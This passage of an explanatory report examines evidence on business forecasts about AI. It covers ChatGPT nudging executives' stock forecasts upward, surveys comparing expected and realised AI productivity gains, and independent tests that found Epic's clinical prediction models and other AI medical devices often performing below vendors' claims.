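*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, *Harvard Business Review*, 2025) describes an experiment on how asking an AI system for help with a forecast affects managers' optimism. About 300 managers and executives saw a chart of the recent share price of Nvidia, which makes chips for AI, and privately forecast the price a month later. Half then discussed the question in small groups, while the other half consulted ChatGPT and were not allowed to talk to each other. Everyone then gave a second forecast.

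The two halves started with similar expectations. The ChatGPT users then raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20 (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). A month later, it turned out that these revisions had made the ChatGPT users' forecasts less accurate and the peer groups' forecasts more accurate.

The $7.31 difference between the groups is the stronger result, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. The result on accuracy is much weaker, because every forecast was for Nvidia's share price one month ahead. If the shares had done better, ChatGPT might have appeared to improve people's judgement. The version of ChatGPT in the study also lacked current market data, which a manager would normally have today.

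The researchers also report that ChatGPT made people more overconfident, citing as evidence that more of them gave forecasts with decimals. Decimals are a poor measure of overprecision, because someone who copies $141.37 from a chatbot may be quite unsure of it. The researchers could have checked by asking for a range. They recommend using AI first and then debating its answer with colleagues, which is sensible, but no group in the experiment did both.

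One of their explanations is that ChatGPT extrapolated from Nvidia's past rise. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found this tendency in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave the model ten years of monthly returns for each of 500 randomly chosen cases, without naming the companies. Its forecasts for the next month averaged 2.0%, compared with 1.38% for the past returns it was given and 1.12% for the actual returns that followed.

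GPT-4o was overprecise as well as optimistic. Its 80% ranges contained the actual return 69% of the time, whereas ranges taken straight from the past returns would have contained it 78% of the time. Although the model was optimistic, most of the misses were above the range, because a few shares make very large gains in any month and the model's upper limits were too low to allow for them. People can do far worse. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary by Markus' Academy of a talk by Green, mentions a study of senior executives whose ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

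Telling the model about the problem helped only a little. In a separate test, GPT-4o gave too much weight to recent returns when it ranked shares by expected performance. The best of several rewritten prompts reduced this bias by about 30%. Models from Anthropic and Google behaved similarly. These models are old, so a manager can't assume that current models make errors of the same size.

A model's optimism may also come from missing information. *Harvard: ChatGPT has a "foreign bias" on stock picks*, published by Boing Boing, reports a study of about 5,000 Chinese companies in which ChatGPT's share price forecasts were 12.5% higher than those of DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave ChatGPT Chinese news, much of which was negative. A chatbot could be too optimistic about a new AI product for the same reason if most of the published information about it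 is the vendor's marketing, though none of these studies tested that.

### From forecasts to adoption decisions

The developers in these experiments made forecasts about two-hour tasks they would do themselves, whereas a committee approving an AI system judges a sponsor's forecast of what hundreds of other people will do over several years. Discussion made the Nvidia forecasts more cautious, but nobody in those groups had written the proposal or hoped to run the project. With a keen sponsor or chief executive in the room, discussion might make forecasts more optimistic. Participants also never had to estimate the risk of harm, such as the chance that a system would leak data or mislead a customer.

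In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff used a large survey of German companies to give randomly chosen respondents information about AI's documented productivity gains or about how many companies in their industry had adopted it. Both kinds of information made respondents expect more from AI, but neither made them more certain. A year later, companies were more likely to have adopted AI if the respondent had received the information and had a lot of authority over decisions.

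So a small amount of favourable information can change what a company does, at least when it reaches the right person. The information here was accurate, and the companies that acted on it may have been right to. But a manager who can't tell a sound study from a vendor's brochure might respond to both the same way.

Unfavourable information also affects managers' willingness to adopt AI, even when it has nothing to do with whether the product works. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* describes an experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Those who watched a video about AI replacing workers became less willing to adopt AI or argue for it, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. These were stated intentions, which may not last. If they do, some companies will adopt too little AI because managers fear for their staff, even when they forecast large benefits.

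Neither experiment compared the managers' forecasts with what AI later saved, but a large company could do so by adapting METR's design. In the earlier example of fifty call centres, all the managers could forecast the savings before head office installed the agent in 25 centres chosen at random. The difference in costs between the two halves would show what the agent saved on average, and managers couldn't distort the comparison by holding back the work they most wanted AI to do.

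## Surveys of what executives expect and what they report

Few companies test AI systems by random assignment, so most evidence about executives' forecasts comes from surveys. Executives typically report small gains from AI so far and expect larger ones soon. This might be optimism bias, but nobody can check a three-year forecast until the three years have passed. A few surveys have run long enough to compare older forecasts about AI with later reports. In these surveys, companies predicted fairly well whether they would use AI but seem to have predicted its effects on jobs less well.

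### Small gains so far and larger ones expected

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Each executive answered for their own company. The American and British panels do not pay people to take part, and recruiters confirm each person's job by telephone. This matters because impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of such groups.

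About 69% of the companies were using AI, but 89% of executives said it had not changed productivity (sales per employee) over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not changed employment. For the next three years, 60% expected no change in productivity, 25% expected a gain of less than 5%, and 12% expected a larger gain.

To turn these answers into averages, the researchers counted every gain of less than 5% as 2.5% and every larger gain as 7.5%. This gives an average gain of 0.29% so far and an average expected gain of 1.4%. About 0.9 points of the expected gain come from the 12% of executives who expected a large gain (0.12 × 7.5). If those executives actually expected 15%, the average expected gain would be about 2.3%. Most executives expected no gain, so if the average forecast is too high, it is because a minority expected too much.

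Expectations also differed between countries, and past results don't explain the differences. American executives expected a gain of 2.3% and British executives 1.9%, while German and Australian executives expected 0.9%. But the Australians reported the largest gain so far, at 0.49%, compared with 0.24% to 0.29% in the other three countries.

Executives could be right to expect a gain almost five times as large as the one they report for the past three years, because many companies adopted AI recently and the tools have improved. In the British panel, the share of companies using AI rose from 61% to 71% between early 2025 and the following winter, so for many companies the past three years include long periods without it. If the retailer from the earlier sections signed its first AI contract today, it could correctly expect a gain over the next three years even though it had truthfully reported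 none for the past three.

The British panel will provide an early test, because its executives answered the same questions in early 2025. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.5% over three years, and by the following winter they expected 1.9%. If the 1.5% gain came at an even pace, productivity would have risen about 0.4% in the roughly nine months between the surveys. British executives reported less than 0.3% for the previous three years. The gains are therefore behind an even pace, but they may speed up, and the period covered by the 2025 forecast does not end until early 2028. Even then, the researchers will be comparing the forecast with executives' own estimates of AI's effect.

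Yotzov and colleagues asked US executives and about 3,000 US employees the same questions about AI. The employees expected AI to raise employment at their companies by 0.5% over three years, while the executives expected it to cut employment by 1.2%. If both samples represent the same kinds of companies, at least one group is wrong. The employees also expected a smaller productivity gain than the executives did, at 0.9%. It isn't obvious which group to believe, because executives know more about a company's plans but employees know more about the daily work.

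### Perceived and implied gains

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs), what AI had done for their companies in 2025 and what they expected in 2026. The researchers estimated the productivity gain both by asking directly how much AI had changed output per worker and by calculating it from the executives' answers about revenue and employment.

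| Average gain from AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived by executives | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by their answers on revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The implied gain is the change in revenue that an executive attributes to AI minus the change in employment they attribute to it. If the retailer's CFO says that AI raised revenue by 1% and left employment unchanged, the implied gain is 1%, even if the CFO also says that output per worker rose by 3%. The implied gains for 2025 ranged from about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services to about 0.8% in finance.

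Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between the two estimates probably comes from delayed revenue and from quality improvements that revenue does not yet reflect. If the retailer's agent gives better answers, for example, customers may stay longer, but their extra purchases will come later. In a May 2026 revision of the paper, they add that staff may finish tasks faster with AI but still spend a lot of time experimenting and learning to use it.

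They also point out that the perceived gain for 2025 is close to the implied gain for 2026 in all four sectors they studied, as would happen with a delay of about a year. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, so the match shows that these executives expect revenue to catch up with their impressions. Only the results for 2026 can show whether it did.

Other explanations are less comfortable. Workers may save time without producing more, or competition may force a company to pass its savings on to customers. Executives may also believe in gains that didn't happen, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

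The implied gain also relies on the executives' own estimates of how much revenue AI had brought in, which are difficult to make because revenue also depends on prices, competitors and the economy. The smallest increase they could choose was 1% to 5%, so someone who thought AI had added half a percent would probably have chosen "little to no change", which the researchers counted as zero. The gap remained when the researchers assigned other values to the ranges. The executives' answers about productivity don't fit their answers about revenue and employment, but which are wrong can't be determined from the survey.

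Most of these companies had spent so little on AI that it would be surprising if they had already seen large gains. The median company spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $35,000 in 2026. A CFO who plans to spend much more has a reason to expect larger gains, although the plan may itself depend on an optimistic forecast.

### Executives' record on other forecasts

If executives were overoptimistic about business in general, their sales forecasts should be too high. Baslandze and colleagues, in an *Internet Appendix* (2026), compare the CFO panel's forecasts with what the same companies later reported. They plot the average forecast against the average result for growth in sales, prices, wages and unit costs, for each of 14 industries and each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasts were close to the results on all four measures. In an earlier period the panel had been too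 pessimistic, because it did not foresee the strong recovery in sales in 2021.

This counts against a general optimism bias among these executives. It doesn't show that individual executives forecast well, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an industry's average. It also doesn't test for overprecision.

Yotzov and colleagues compared executives' forecasts of sales and employment growth at individual companies with the results a year later. They describe the forecasts as accurate, and companies that expected to grow faster did tend to grow faster. But the slope between expected and actual growth was only about 0.5 (0.49 for sales and 0.47 for employment). When one company expected sales growth 10 percentage points higher than another's, its actual growth was on average about 5 points higher. Perfectly calibrated forecasts would have a slope of 1, so companies with the highest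 forecasts tended to overestimate their growth and those with the lowest tended to underestimate it.

The shrinkage described in the section on formal models corrects for this. If forecasts about AI also have a slope of 0.5, an executive who expects a gain 4 points above the average company's should plan for about 2 points above it. A slope of 0.5 is no reason to halve the average forecast of 1.4%, though, because a group of forecasts can have that slope and still be right on average.

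Forecasts about AI may also be less accurate than forecasts about sales. A finance director forecasts sales every year and regularly learns how accurate the forecast was, but company accounts don't show how much productivity came from AI.

### Earlier AI forecasts and later reports

The longest record of forecasts about AI comes from the US Census Bureau, which regularly asks businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to use it in six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), compared these forecasts with actual use between 2023 and 2026. Adoption was at first slower than businesses had expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations. According to BEA's summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, but their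 accuracy varied greatly between industries.

Other analyses of the same survey also found that businesses' recent forecasts were accurate. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that around 9% of businesses at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use was in line with that by the end of June. EIG, a US research group, found that businesses had also anticipated a change in the pace of adoption in early 2025.

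In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than 25% within six months, but it grew by only 14%, according to the trade publication TechInformed's report on Highfill and Samuels' paper. Few businesses used AI at the time, so an error of a percentage point or two was large in relative terms.

These forecasts are easier than most of those in a business case, because a company largely controls whether it uses AI and is looking only six months ahead. Errors can also cancel out in national totals. If ten companies plan to adopt AI and don't, while ten others adopt it without planning to, the total is right even though twenty companies were wrong. A company can also correctly predict that it will buy a product but badly misjudge what the product will do for it.

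In Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys in both August 2024 and August 2025, around 13% of service companies using AI in the New York area expected to lay off workers because of it within six months. Only 1% reported such layoffs in the 2025 survey, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025). A year later the figure was 4%, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). The table compares these forecasts with the national ones.

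| Forecast | Expected | Reported later |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over six months in the share of US businesses using AI, from the third quarter of 2023 | More than 25% | 14% |
| Share of US businesses using AI by the second quarter of 2026 | Over 20% | Just over 21% |
| New York service companies laying off workers because of AI, forecast in August 2024 | About 13% | 1% |
| New York service companies laying off workers because of AI, forecast in August 2025 | 13% | 4% |
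| New York service companies hiring fewer workers because of AI, forecast in August 2025 | Nearly 25% | About 15% |

The New York comparison is weaker than it looks because the periods do not match. In August 2024, companies forecast layoffs through February 2025, but the next survey covered layoffs between February and August 2025. The 1% therefore leaves out any company that laid off workers on schedule in the autumn of 2024. The forecast was also plausible, since 10% of service companies using AI said in the 2024 survey that they had already laid off workers because of it. And the share of service companies using AI grew from 25% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, so the forecasts and the later reports describe partly different companies.

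Still, the reports fell short of the forecasts both times. In the same surveys, 44% of service companies in August 2025 expected to use AI in the next six months, and a year later 61% were using it. The two periods don't match here either, but companies may well have underestimated how fast AI would spread and overestimated how fast it would replace workers. If so, a business case that depends on lower staff costs would be too optimistic, even if the staff were happily using the product.

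Limited use of AI within companies helps explain the small number of layoffs. At the median New York service company using AI in 2026, only 17% of workers used it. If each of those workers became 5% more productive, the company's overall productivity would rise by less than 1%.

Highfill and Samuels also compared the reasons businesses gave for adopting AI between 2016 and 2018 with later results in each industry, to see whether companies got what they wanted. Productivity grew relatively faster in industries where expanding the range of goods or services had been a relatively strong reason. But where businesses had wanted to automate work, labour's contribution to output did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The data cover whole industries, so they can't show whether any particular company achieved its aim. Baslandze and colleagues found a similar pattern among individual companies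 in 2025. Companies that had invested to improve products or reach customers reported larger implied gains, while those that wanted to cut labour costs did not.

### Why surveys of returns disagree

Surveys can differ widely even on how many businesses use AI. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI in the months after December 2025. Yotzov and colleagues' US figure was 78% in November 2025. Their figure gives more weight to companies with more employees, which use AI more often, and their list of technologies included robotics and image processing. Results also depend on how the question is worded. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". When it changed the question to cover any business function, the reported share almost doubled.

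Questions about returns are vaguer, so the answers vary even more. In a survey by the consulting firm EY, 98% of respondents reported positive returns from AI. HFS Research, a technology advisory firm, found that 33% of its respondents said their main AI programme met its business case. McKinsey, another consulting firm, found that 37% of its respondents saw some effect on profit.

One company could be among EY's 98% and outside both of the other groups. Suppose the retailer's agent resolves 30% of enquiries instead of the 50% forecast in the business case. It saves $300,000 a year, which is a positive return but less than the forecast $1.3 million. If the retailer's operating profit is $300 million, the saving adds only 0.1%, and its finance director could reasonably say that AI has had no effect on profit.

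Survey results also depend on who responds. When Baslandze and colleagues counted only companies that had invested in AI, the implied gains for 2025 ranged from 0.8% to 1.5% by sector, roughly double those for all companies. A survey that mainly reaches people who run AI programmes would probably get still more favourable answers, because those people have reputations and budgets to protect. Consulting firms that sell advice on AI also have an interest in the results they report, since they can use either success or a lack of it to promote their services.

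The HFS question is the most useful of the three for detecting optimism because it compares a result with a forecast. If business cases were unbiased median forecasts, about half of programmes should meet them, so a rate of 33% suggests that they are too favourable. But some programmes may not have reached the date when they were due to pay off. If a third of programmes had not, the 33% that met their business case would be about half of the rest. Companies also choose their main programmes partly for their high forecasts, so the optimizer's curse would produce some disappointment even if the individual forecasts were unbiased.

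### Acting before the results arrive

Uncertain returns don't seem to make companies cautious. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) found that only 6% of companies would scale back their investment if AI failed to deliver in 2026. This could be sensible, because one year is a short trial for a technology that may take several years to pay off, and Tewari's model shows that a company can gain from a project that loses money if it learns enough from it. But a company that would continue after a bad year should be able to name a result that would make it stop. Otherwise its forecasts don't influence its decisions, and making them more accurate won't help.

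Some companies cut jobs before AI can do the work, and these cuts are harder to reverse than spending on software. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives about jobs that companies had cut based on what they expected AI to do. If that forecast is wrong, the company has lost experienced people and may have to pay to replace them, while its customers wait longer for help.

Such cuts may seem to conflict with the New York surveys, in which layoffs were rare, and with the executives who told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment. Companies can shrink without laying anyone off, which may partly explain the difference. British executives who expected AI to reduce employment thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because investors are likely to prefer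 that explanation to weak sales.

Cutting jobs early can also make a forecast look correct when it isn't. If a company cuts 2% of its staff and its sales hold up for a while because the remaining staff work harder, sales per employee rise by about 2%, even if the AI system contributes nothing. The productivity measures used by Yotzov and colleagues and by Baslandze and colleagues would include this increase if executives attributed it to AI. In the CFO survey, large companies expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% in 2026 and had an implied productivity gain of about 2.4%, more than a quarter of which would come from having fewer employees. To find out whether the AI system is doing the work, the company would need to measure that work directly, for example by counting the enquiries the agent resolves and the customers who have to ask again.

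The way a purchase begins can affect the forecast too. A 2026 study by the research firm Gartner describes reactive buying, in which a company looks for an AI product because its board or chief executive is urging it to. The sponsor writes the business case after someone more senior has made most of the decision. Even an honest sponsor may search harder for benefits than for problems, and a less honest one can tell which numbers will be welcome. The company is also likely to compare AI products only with each other, even though hiring two more people or fixing a confusing returns page might save more money.

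Executives may not mention this pressure when they explain their investments. The CFOs in Baslandze and colleagues' survey rated production efficiency as their most important reason for investing in AI, at 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, and rated reducing labour costs at only 2.0. But pressure from a board or chief executive wasn't among the nine reasons they were asked to rate. Even if it had been, a CFO might prefer to cite efficiency.

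A chief executive's own confidence in AI could also lead a company to buy it. Yotzov and colleagues found that in the United States and the United Kingdom, chief executives personally use AI more often than other senior executives do. Executives overall use it for an average of only about 1.5 hours a week, so a chief executive may be judging an AI customer-service agent largely from drafting emails with a chatbot.

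Evidence that overconfident chief executives adopt AI sooner than others would not by itself show that they make bad purchases. They might be correcting for overly cautious colleagues, or running the kinds of companies that benefit most from AI. In the British panel, more productive companies and those with younger directors were already more likely to use AI, so a researcher would have to allow for such differences before crediting or blaming the chief executive's personality. A better test would be whether AI projects fall further short of their forecasts under overconfident chief executives than under others at similar companies.

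## Vendor claims compared with independent tests

Many of the figures in a business case come from vendors. Anyone with the right data can test a vendor's claim about a product today, whereas a company has to wait years to check a long-term forecast. Hospital researchers have repeatedly tested vendors' claims about software that predicts which patients will become seriously ill. Some of the vendors' figures were far too high and others were about right, and the same product could score well or badly depending on how the researchers tested it.

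Greenberg reports in *Lack of Credibility Stalling AI Investment Decisions* on a 2026 survey of 450 senior technology decision-makers in the United States and Europe. In the survey, 78% thought many AI companies make claims that are hard to verify or compare, and about 61% were unsure which products were credible. The Hoffman Agency, a communications firm, ran the survey and drew lessons from it for vendors' marketing staff, so it benefits if vendors decide they need better messages.

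When the buyers couldn't verify a claim, 37% favoured larger or more established suppliers, although a large supplier's claims can be wrong too. When asked what gives them confidence in a product, 46% chose a clear explanation of how it works, 41% chose customer case studies with measurable outcomes, and only 36% chose independent validation.

### The parts of a pitch

A typical pitch includes a demonstration, a benchmark score, a satisfied customer and an estimate of the return on investment, all of which can mislead the buyer even when they are true.

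In a demonstration, the vendor's staff might show the retailer an agent answering ten customers' messages perfectly. The vendor chooses the messages, and it could easily find ten that the agent always gets right, even if the agent resolves only 30% of the retailer's enquiries. The chance of such an agent resolving ten random enquiries in a row is less than one in 100,000. The retailer could instead pick fifty of last month's enquiries at random and watch the agent attempt them all. That is enough to expose an agent that works only on the vendor's examples, but too few for a precise forecast, since an agent with a true rate of 30% could easily resolve anywhere from 9 to 21 of them.

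A benchmark score can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the vendor counts an enquiry as resolved whenever no employee has to take over. An agent that solves 30 of every 100 enquiries, and frustrates another 20 customers until they give up, then has a resolution rate of 50%. The retailer would pay the vendor $1 for each of those 20 customers, and its business case would count each as a saving of $6. A buyer can ask how the vendor defines success, which cases it left out, which version it tested and who ran the test. It should also ask how many other tests the vendor ran, because luck probably inflated the best of several scores (the optimizer's curse again).

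The satisfied customers that vendors cite are usually real, but the vendors choose which ones to cite. If a vendor has 40 customers whose resolution rates average 35%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the best of them will probably achieve about 52%. Perhaps that customer does well because most of its enquiries are about where a parcel is, in which case it will keep achieving 52%, but a retailer with harder enquiries will not. A retailer considering the product could ask for the names of all the customers that signed up in a particular year, including any that have since left, and choose which of them to call. It could also ask whether the vendor gives customers a discount for recommending the product.

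A return-on-investment estimate can have correct arithmetic but wrong assumptions. If software saves 100 employees half an hour a day, and their time costs $30 an hour, the vendor can claim a saving of $345,000 over 230 working days. The company gets that money only if it pays for fewer hours or if the employees use the time for something equally valuable. The half-hour figure may also come from users' own estimates, which can be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial thought they had saved time when they had lost it. A buyer can ask for the spreadsheet, put in its own figures and find the point at which the purchase stops paying for itself, which for the retailer was a resolution rate of 24%. It can also ask how earlier customers' results compared with the vendor's estimates, because a vendor that has never checked doesn't know whether its estimates are any good.

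### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic Systems, which has about 41% of the US hospital market for electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that uses those records to score each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic gives its customers a performance figure for the model, and hospitals can calculate the same figure for their own patients.

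That figure is the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would produce 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1.0.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, researchers who had tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays found an AUROC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Their results imply that in 1,000 stays, about 66 patients would develop sepsis. The model would raise an alert for about 180 patients, of whom 22 would have sepsis, and would miss the other 44 patients with sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model at the time. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that the two sides had defined the onset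 and timing of sepsis differently.

Five years later, Patel, Crusco and colleagues at the New York hospital group Northwell Health gathered the outside tests of all Epic's prediction models. Their paper, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), includes 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients and pools the results for five models. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets where available.

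| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 (0.61 to 0.70) |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 (0.89 to 0.90) | 0.76 (0.67 to 0.83) |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.68) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 (0.73 to 0.74) | 0.70 (0.68 to 0.73) |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 (0.75 to 0.84) | 0.79 (0.76 to 0.80) |

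Patel and colleagues conclude that the models for sepsis, end-of-life care and readmission fell below Epic's stated ranges. The readmission model was only slightly below, and Epic's figure for it came from a single site. The gap for end-of-life care is much larger, but two of the three outside studies included only cancer patients. In the third, which covered people aged 65 or older, the model scored 0.82. Patel and colleagues leave out the missed-appointments model because Epic gave no range for it, but it fell short by 0.15, about as far as the sepsis model fell below the middle of Epic's range. The deterioration model did almost exactly as well as Epic had reported.

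The sepsis result is the clearest failure. Across its 11 sites, the highest AUROC was 0.72, below the bottom of Epic's range. At nine hospitals in one study, the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. But the pooled average comes from only three studies, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside results for the model range from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital could not have relied on Epic's figure or the pooled average to predict its own result.

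In a reply quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that the studies had mostly tested its first-generation models, that hospitals can tune the current sepsis model to their own patients, and that researchers had independently validated this model at four health systems. It added that it already advises customers to validate and customise its models.

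Epic was referring to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covers 227,091 hospital visits. The new model's AUROC was 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at the four health systems. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so the model scored slightly below that range at one system, within it at another and above it at the other two.

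Epic's reply is therefore fair about the new model. But in August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old model, and 95 were using the new one. All four health systems had also tuned the new model on their own past patients, so the study can't show how well it works without tuning.

Even a model with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms, because few patients have sepsis. When Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis. They also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic warns that the model's scores are unreliable for them. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases. A hospital that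 expected the model to find 60% of its sepsis cases would be expecting too much, although doctors may recognise many of the excluded patients without help.

### Why the same model gets different scores

A model can do worse at a new hospital because it has learned quirks of the few hospitals where the vendor trained it. Its measured performance can also depend on how the test defines the disease. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran Epic's new model at the hospital group Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the results, then compared its scores for 198,494 visits with three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one common in research and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. The patients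 and the model's scores were the same each time, and a vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three figures.

The timing of predictions also affects measured accuracy. A model that raises a patient's score after the doctor has ordered antibiotics will look accurate, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. When Epic developed the first version, it defined the onset of sepsis as the moment when clinicians intervened, and the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. The University of Michigan researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted, which helps explain why their result was so much lower than Epic's. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study in which the old model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment.

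The new model seems better at warning doctors before they suspect sepsis, though the evidence is mixed. At Mass General Brigham, under the research definition, its AUROC didn't fall when the researchers excluded scores recorded after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores recorded after the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues measured the model against the earliest of the three kinds of order and found a much smaller drop, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

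The score also depends on which patients the test includes. About 68% of the visits at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Most of these patients were at low risk, and it's easy to rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with severe pneumonia. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who were all fairly ill, the AUROC was only 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. A hospital that used the model only for such patients would score well below the overall figure, even if the model worked exactly as it had in the test. Similarly, the old model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, cancer patients and patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

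Researchers must also decide whether to judge the model once per patient or once per prediction. The model updates its score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week gets hundreds of scores. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 per patient, but 0.75 to 0.86 per prediction, when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours. The per-patient results are more relevant to a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, and the per-prediction results to one that wants nurses to respond to every alert.

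The retailer should therefore be suspicious of an unexplained resolution rate. It needs to know what the vendor counted as resolved, whether an employee had already stepped in, and what the customers in the test asked about.

### Useful despite an inflated claim

A product can fall short of its vendor's figures and still be worth using. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined the model at two emergency departments. When a child's score passed a threshold, an alert prompted the staff to meet and decide whether to treat for sepsis. The researchers found that the model performed worse than the vendor had reported, but after the hospitals introduced it, children with sepsis received their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average. They also received antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, a result of borderline statistical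 significance.

Deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1% of children with sepsis (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The study also compared one period with another, so the hospitals may have improved for other reasons. The share of visits with a sepsis diagnosis rose after the model arrived, and if the extra cases were milder, the death rate would have fallen even without better care. Some of the benefit may have come from the meetings rather than the model's accuracy. A hospital could still reasonably keep the system, because the aim was faster treatment.

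The retailer could be in the same position. If its agent achieves 30% instead of the 50% the vendor promised, the retailer still saves money, so the exaggeration alone would not justify cancelling the contract. The exaggeration still shouldn't be excused, because a retailer that had staffed for 50% would have too few people to answer the phones.

### How much evidence products have

Epic's models are unusual because so many researchers have tested them. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 100 AI products for analysing medical images that had the CE mark required for sale in Europe. It found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64. Only 18 had evidence of an effect on radiologists' judgements, patients' treatment or health, or costs. The other studies mostly measured how accurate the software was on its own.

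The evidence had improved by March 2023, when Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the review with 173 products. About 66% had peer-reviewed evidence, and 31% had evidence of clinical or economic impact. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with any evidence rose from 39% to 81%. Weak products leaving the market can't explain much of the improvement, because those 85 started only slightly above the 36% for all products in the first review. But only 45% of the newer studies were independent of the vendor, so a buyer who asks for published research may get a paper that the vendor helped to write.

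*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for clinical trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. It linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from a plan made in advance. The paper's table classes four of the 34 as retrospective, and excluding them would reduce the share to 2.2%. Three trials had a patient outcome, such as survival or serious illness, as their main measure.

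These counts probably understate the evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials through links in the FDA's summaries and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They found registered trials for 0.3% of radiology devices, whereas Antonissen and colleagues found some evidence of clinical or economic impact for 31% of European radiology products. The reviews covered different markets, and a published paper is a much easier standard to meet than a registered trial linked from an FDA summary.

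FDA clearance doesn't prove that a device helps patients. Most AI devices reach the US market because the manufacturer has shown they are substantially equivalent to an existing product. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, Cajas Ordóñez suggests asking the vendor for the registration number and main outcome of the device's clinical trial, and asking whether the trial's patients resemble the buyer's own and which patients it excluded. Not every product needs such a trial. Van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that if software only takes a measurement that a radiologist would otherwise take, showing that the measurement is accurate may be enough.

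### Legal research tools

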